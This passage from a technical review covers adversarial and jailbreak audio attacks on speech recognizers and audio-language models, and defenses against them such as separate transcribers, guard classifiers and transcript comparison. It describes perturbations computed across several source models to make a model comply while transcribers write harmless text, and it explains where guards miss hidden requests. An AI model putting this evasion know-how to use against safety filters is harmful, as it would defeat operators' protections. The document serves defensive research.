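The study also partly supports both sides of the earlier dispute. The researchers left dropout on during the attack. Dropout randomly disables parts of the source model at each step, which keeps the perturbation from depending on any one part. Without it, the attack worked faster on the source model but stopped transferring, so robustness matters, as Chen and colleagues argued in 2021. But even with dropout, the clips didn't make recognizers without pretraining write the attacker's text, so robustness alone wasn't enough.

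Whisper wasn't among the 12 recognizers. It was trained on transcribed speech, which makes it more like the four in the last row. One of those, Speech2Text, also generates its output with a decoder, and it had an error rate of 63% on the clips. So the attack's near-total failure against Whisper-small in *Hearing the Unspoken* probably doesn't extend to every recognizer with a decoder, or to stronger attacks that cover the whole recording.

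Separate weights are therefore weak evidence that a transcriber is independent of the model it checks. SpeechGPT's encoder is HuBERT, and WavLLM has a WavLM encoder beside its Whisper one. A transcriber built on wav2vec 2.0 might share more weaknesses with these models than its separate weights suggest. Whisper would probably be a better choice for checking SpeechGPT, which doesn't use Whisper's encoder, but it is a questionable choice for checking LLaMA-Omni, which does.

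### Computing on several models at once

An attacker who doesn't know which recognizer will receive a clip can add up the losses of several source models and look for a perturbation that works on all of them. This should favor weaknesses the models share over quirks of any one model. Olivier and colleagues did this with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third model, Data2Vec, to decide which version of each perturbation to keep.

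Combining two models doesn't seem to have been essential. In simpler tests, perturbations computed on the large HuBERT model alone scored 56% to 84% by letters on six other pretrained recognizers. Combining two similar models also didn't produce clips that worked on very different ones. The four recognizers without pretraining still wrote almost none of the attacker's words.

Using a more varied set of source models might improve transfer. *Hearing the Unspoken* proposes training its noise generator on wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper together, but leaves testing this to future work. For an attack on an audio-language model, the natural set would be the model itself and a few common transcribers, with a separate goal for each, such as making the model comply while the transcribers write something harmless.

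If the transcriber is one of those source models, the attack does not need to transfer. Anyone can download Whisper's weights, so an attacker who suspects that a system uses Whisper can include it among the source models.

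## What a separate recognizer adds as a defense

Two studies from 2026 measured how well a separate speech model protects audio-language models, but neither used audio that an attacker had optimized with gradients. An older method, which compares the transcripts of several recognizers, did very well on optimized clips. However, it was protecting a recognizer, and it needs changes to protect a model that answers questions or takes actions.

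### Replacing the audio with a transcript

*AEGIS* tests Whisper large-v3 as one of several defenses for Qwen2-Audio, using three sets of spoken jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged Qwen2-Audio's answers.

| Spoken jailbreaks | Unsafe answers, no defense | Unsafe answers with Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Text jailbreaks read by synthetic voices | 12.55% | 12.15% |
| Harmful requests in varied voices, or with words spelled out | 16.70% | 31.09% |
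| Harmful content in conversations between several speakers | 42.45% | 3.17% |

Whisper made almost no difference to the number of unsafe answers on the first set, nearly doubled it on the second, and cut it by more than 90% on the third. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 1.4 percentage points, from 36.8% to 38.2%.

Liao and colleagues describe the setup only as preprocessing based on speech recognition. This probably means that Qwen2-Audio received Whisper's transcript instead of the recording, which would make this a transcript-only pipeline. If the model also received the recording, a perturbation could still have reached its encoder.

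That distinction probably doesn't affect these results, because none of the clips seem to contain a perturbation computed from gradients. The first set comes from *Audio Jailbreak* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used synthetic voices with four English accents to read known text jailbreaks aloud. The paper also includes an altered version, with changes such as pitch shifts and added rain that were chosen by trying different settings, without gradients. Liao and colleagues appear to have used the unaltered version. The third set comes from *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Mitigation with SALMONN-Guard* (2025), which builds jailbreaks from overlapping speech, background sounds and dialogue.

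The experiment therefore mostly shows how differently Qwen2-Audio responds to the same request in spoken and written form, not whether Whisper removes the effect of adversarial audio. Whisper may have made the second set more dangerous by recognizing unusual voices better than Qwen2-Audio does, or by turning spelled-out words into letters that the model could easily reassemble. For the conversations, a transcript without speaker labels might have made the harmful content more obvious, or jumbled it so much that the model had nothing to answer, and either would lower the unsafe rate.

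Their own defense, AEGIS, did much better on the same tests. It detects signs of risk in Qwen2-Audio's middle layers and strengthens refusal in later ones. Unsafe answers fell to 0.8% or less on all three sets, even when the training data excluded the set under test, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.3 points. AEGIS also requires access to the model's internals and relies on the same audio encoder that an attacker would target.

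### A guard that receives the same audio

A guard is a classifier that checks a request and can block it before the main model responds. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, built one that classifies speech without waiting for a transcript. It is not unrelated to Whisper, because its first stage is a frozen Whisper-small encoder. The guard averages the encoder's vectors $e_t$ over all $T$ time steps,

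$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

and a small network then turns $h$ into a probability that the speech is malicious. Only this network, with about 130,000 parameters, needed training. Whisper's decoder can produce a transcript at the same time, but the guard's decision doesn't depend on it.

On 947 test clips, the guard missed 7 of the 300 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1 of the 647 safe ones. The clips were studio recordings of English-speaking actors, much like its training data. They included attempts to extract passwords and override instructions, but apparently no gradient-based attacks.

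*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports a harder test. The researchers placed the guard in front of ten open models and compared it with a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| Attack | No defense | VoiceShield guard | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with no disguise | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
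| Standard jailbreak wording, read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 edits to the recording | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| Average | 24.5% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

The guard stopped nearly all attacks that used standard jailbreak wording, which resembles its training examples, but did little against requests hidden among harmless tasks. One reason may be that the guard averages over the whole recording. An undisguised request lasted about six seconds and the disguised recordings about 26, so the harmful part may have contributed less than a quarter of the average. Ranjan and colleagues consider the averaging an advantage because it reduces the influence of brief noises.

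The guard also barely affected the attack that varied language, accent, emotion and speed. This attack succeeds if any of the 20 versions works, so the guard has to catch every version that the model would obey. If there are three such versions and the guard has an independent 50% chance of catching each, it catches all three only one time in eight.

The results don't suggest that the guard did worse on models whose encoders derive from Whisper. With the guard added, the same attack's success rate fell from 55% to 48% on Audio Flamingo 3, whose encoder derives from Whisper large-v3, and stayed at 53% on Phi-4-Multimodal, whose encoder is unrelated to Whisper. On Voxtral-Small, it rose from 66% to 67%. A guard that only blocks requests can't help an attacker, so differences this small are probably noise.

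These attacks are a poor test of shared weaknesses, though, because they search over voices and ordinary edits instead of using an encoder's gradients. The guard's encoder also shares no weights with Whisper large-v3. A guard built on large-v3's own encoder would receive the same vectors as LLaMA-Omni. Sharing the encoder could help against an imitated spoken command, since the guard would receive the command too, but it might hurt if the perturbation that suppresses a refusal also lowers the guard's estimate of risk.

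### Comparing several transcripts

Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, used extra recognizers to detect attacks on a main one. The idea comes from software engineering, where several teams write the same program independently so that a flaw in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. The method has three steps:

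1. The main recognizer and one or more extra recognizers transcribe the recording at the same time.
2. The system converts each transcript into a code for its pronunciation and scores how similar the main transcript is to each of the others, from 0 to 1. Using pronunciation reduces the effect of spelling differences between words that sound alike.
3. A classifier uses the scores to decide whether the recording is adversarial.

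In one example, the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the attacker's phrase is "a sight for sore eyes". The main recognizer, DeepSpeech 0.1.0, output the attacker's phrase. Google's and Amazon's recognizers output the speaker's words, and DeepSpeech 0.1.1 output "I wish you live". All three extra transcripts differ sharply from the main one, so the defense flags the audio as an attack.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 ordinary recordings and 2,400 adversarial ones that all fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0. Of the adversarial recordings, 1,800 came from Carlini and Wagner's gradient method and 600 from a method that needs no access to the model's internals.

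| Extra recognizers | Accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

The newer version of DeepSpeech worked about as well as the commercial services, so Zeng and colleagues concluded that an operator needn't worry much about how similar the recognizers are. That conclusion is now doubtful because later attacks transferred between recognizers with similar pretraining.

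Zeng and colleagues prepared for such attacks, but they had no clips that fooled several recognizers, so they made up sets of similarity scores, high for the recognizers that a hypothetical clip would fool and low for the rest. A classifier trained only on the real attacks caught 30% to 65% of the hypothetical clips that fooled the main recognizer and two of the three extra ones. Training on such hypothetical clips brought accuracy to 97.2%, but false alarms rose to 3.5%. The method can't detect a clip that makes every recognizer write the same text, and it will probably also miss one whose real words closely resemble the attacker's command.

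*WaveGuard* needs only one recognizer. It transcribes both the recording $x$ and a transformed copy $g(x)$, for instance a compressed one, and raises an alarm if

$$d(C(x),\, C(g(x))) > t$$

where $C$ is the recognizer, $d$ is the character error rate between the two transcripts, and $t$ is a threshold. The method relies on perturbations being fragile, so that a small change in the sound alters the attacker's text but leaves ordinary speech recognizable. This avoids the cost of a second model, but both transcripts come from the same weights.

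### How often two recognizers fail together

Suppose a perturbation fools one recognizer with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.05. If the two events are independent, it fools both with probability

$$0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$$

or 2% of the time. If every clip that fools the second recognizer also fools the first, it fools both 5% of the time. It can't be more than 5%, because the second recognizer fails no more often than that. For 1,000 clips, the two cases look like this:

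| | Independent failures | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both fooled | 20 | 50 |
| Only the first fooled | 380 | 350 |
| Only the second fooled | 30 | 0 |
| Neither fooled | 570 | 600 |

The worst case, complete overlap, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.28 here, because one failure is much rarer than the other.

However many recognizers there are, they can all fail together no more often than the most resistant one fails. Three fine-tuned copies of Whisper that each fail on 40% of clips would all fail together on 6.4% if their failures were independent. But copies of one model tend to inherit the same weaknesses, so the true figure could be as high as 40%. Adding a recognizer that fails on 5% of clips caps the joint failure rate at 5%, however correlated the failures are.

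This guarantee applies to a filter that blocks a harmful request if it is recognizable in either transcript. Comparing the transcripts gives a different result, because the alarm is raised only when they disagree. They disagree when the perturbation fools exactly one recognizer, which in the table happens for 410 clips in the independent case and 350 with complete overlap. They may also disagree when it fools both, if the recognizers make different mistakes. When it fools neither, both transcribe the speaker's words, so there is no alarm even if the audio-language model obeys a hidden command.

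### When the system gives answers

Zeng and colleagues included the recognizer under attack in their comparison. It always wrote the attacker's text, so one correct transcript from another recognizer was enough to expose the attack. But an audio-language model normally produces an answer or an action instead of a transcript, and comparing Whisper with an unrelated recognizer leaves out the model the attacker fooled.

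One solution is to ask the audio-language model for a transcript too, and compare it with the separate recognizer's. This should work against Ziv and colleagues' "Unlock the door" clips if the separate recognizer transcribes the real words. It is less promising against perturbations that steer an answer, because the model may transcribe the speaker's words correctly when the instruction changes from "answer the user" to "transcribe this", and the two transcripts would then match.

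Another solution is to give the separate transcript to a text model and check whether its reply agrees with the audio-language model's. Character error rate no longer works here, since two good answers to the same question may share few words. Chen and colleagues, who hijacked Voxtral, make a similar point about *WaveGuard*, whose measure suits speech recognizers. The check has to compare meaning, which is harder to judge, and random variation between answers will cause some disagreements.

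Actions are easier to compare. If the speaker asks about the weather and the audio-language model tries to email the user's calendar to a stranger, a text model with the same tools would read the transcript "How's the weather today?" and look up a forecast. The system could hold back the email because the two actions don't match. This requires a second language model only when the first one tries to act. But it would block some legitimate requests that depend on sound, such as "add this song to my playlist", because the transcript doesn't identify the song. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of check against adversarial audio.

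Chen and colleagues had more success with a detector that uses the audio-language model's internal attention. About 98% of the clips it flagged were adversarial, and it caught 93% of the adversarial clips. Like AEGIS, it requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a hosted voice service couldn't add it.

### False alarms from noise and accents

Recognizers also disagree when nobody is attacking them. Zeng and colleagues set their detector's threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary recordings. When they added plain noise with four times the energy of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB) to 118 recordings, the detector flagged more than 90% of them. They counted these as successful detections of untargeted attacks, but the detector could also flag a user talking beside a busy road.

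Accents can have the same effect. Ranjan and colleagues put typical word error rates for noisy speech at 8% to 12%. Two recognizers that each get 10% of words wrong can disagree on up to about 20% of words. If an accent raises both error rates to 25%, the recognizers can disagree on up to half the words. A disagreement threshold that works for most users could therefore lock out people whose accents are rare in the training data. Converting transcripts into pronunciation codes helps only when the recognizers choose different words that sound alike.

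A guard that doesn't use a transcript also makes mistakes. In its own test, VoiceShield's one false alarm was on a speaker with a non-native accent whose speech overlapped with another person's, and four of its seven misses had heavy background noise. Ranjan and colleagues didn't document which accents were in the training data. In the ten-model study, the guard blocked at least 13.6% of the harmless requests, even though a synthetic voice read them in a neutral accent. Many were about sensitive subjects, such as a story whose main character uses heroin, so the topic may have been the main cause of the blocking.

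When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 recordings a day and ten are adversarial. At the 1.71% rate that Zeng and colleagues measured with Google's recognizer alone, the service would get about 1,710 false alarms and at most ten real ones. At the 0.04% they measured with all three recognizers, it would get about 40 false alarms. These rates come from clean audiobook readings, and real users would probably trigger more. An operator could make false alarms much less disruptive by asking "Did you want me to unlock the door?" instead of refusing.

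### Whisper or an unrelated recognizer

Suppose an operator wants to protect a model whose encoder is identical to Whisper large-v3's. The earlier arguments about transfer lead to these predictions, most of them untested:

| Attack | Whisper large-v3 writes | An unrelated recognizer writes |
|---|---|---|
| A spoken command imitated in harmless speech | Probably the command | Probably the speaker's words |
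| A steered answer or action, with harmless speech | Probably the speaker's words | Probably the speaker's words |
| A suppressed refusal, with a spoken harmful request | Probably the request | Probably the request |

Running both Whisper and an unrelated recognizer may be the best choice for the imitated command. Whisper would stand in for the audio-language model, as DeepSpeech 0.1.0 did in Zeng and colleagues' system, and its transcript would differ from the unrelated recognizer's. The unrelated recognizer alone would give the filter only innocent text. The steered answer is the hardest case because neither transcript reveals it, so the operator has to check the answer or the action itself.

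Current attacks usually leave the words of a spoken harmful request intact, so either Whisper or an unrelated recognizer may be enough against them. An unrelated recognizer should work better against an attack that also garbles the transcript by exploiting weaknesses in Whisper's encoder. Ordinary fine-tuning of Whisper doesn't provide the same independence, though training it to resist attacks reduces the damage.

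Poor accuracy can outweigh the advantage of an unrelated recognizer. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi, which made many mistakes on ordinary speech, as the only extra recognizer, detection accuracy fell below 80%. A filter has the same problem because it can't catch a harmful request that the recognizer has mistranscribed. Suppose Whisper keeps 97% of ordinary harmful requests recognizable but only 80% of those with a perturbation, while an unrelated recognizer keeps 90% of both. If one harmful request in twenty has a perturbation, Whisper keeps about 96% recognizable overall, compared with 90% for the other recognizer. But if an attacker always adds the perturbation, Whisper keeps only 80% recognizable, while the other recognizer still keeps 90%. The better choice depends on whether the operator is more concerned about ordinary misuse or a skilled attacker.

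These comparisons may not hold if the attacker also optimizes against the recognizers. Other defenses have the same problem. Sadasivan and colleagues found that passing audio through EnCodec, a neural compression program, stopped almost all of their attacks, but warn that an attacker who knows about such a defense could adapt to it. Neither the Whisper test in *AEGIS* nor the ten-model study of VoiceShield included attackers who adapted to the defense.

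The delay a recognizer adds depends more on how it is connected than on whether it is related to Whisper. In a transcript-only pipeline, the user waits for each stage in turn. Ranjan and colleagues report 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcription with Whisper-small and another 50 to 100 for a text filter. Their guard takes 45 to 60 milliseconds on a fast graphics card and 90 to 120 on a mid-range one. It can save time when it blocks a request, because the main model never runs. With the guard, the average response time fell from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds for requests that all ten models refused and rose from 6.3 to 6.6 seconds for requests they all answered.

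Running recognizers in parallel reduces delay because the system waits only for the slowest one. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, adding DeepSpeech 0.1.1 on the same computer added 0.065 seconds per recording, compared with 8.8 seconds for the main recognizer. Amazon's online service took much longer, which they attributed to its servers. An unrelated recognizer that the operator can run locally may therefore be more practical than a better one in the cloud.

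A separate recognizer also adds computation for every recording it processes. A guard that reuses the audio-language model's own encoder would add almost none, but it would lose the independence that makes a separate model useful. To limit the extra computation, a system could run one recognizer on every recording and a second, unrelated one only before the model sends a message, spends money or unlocks a door, when users are also most likely to accept a short wait.
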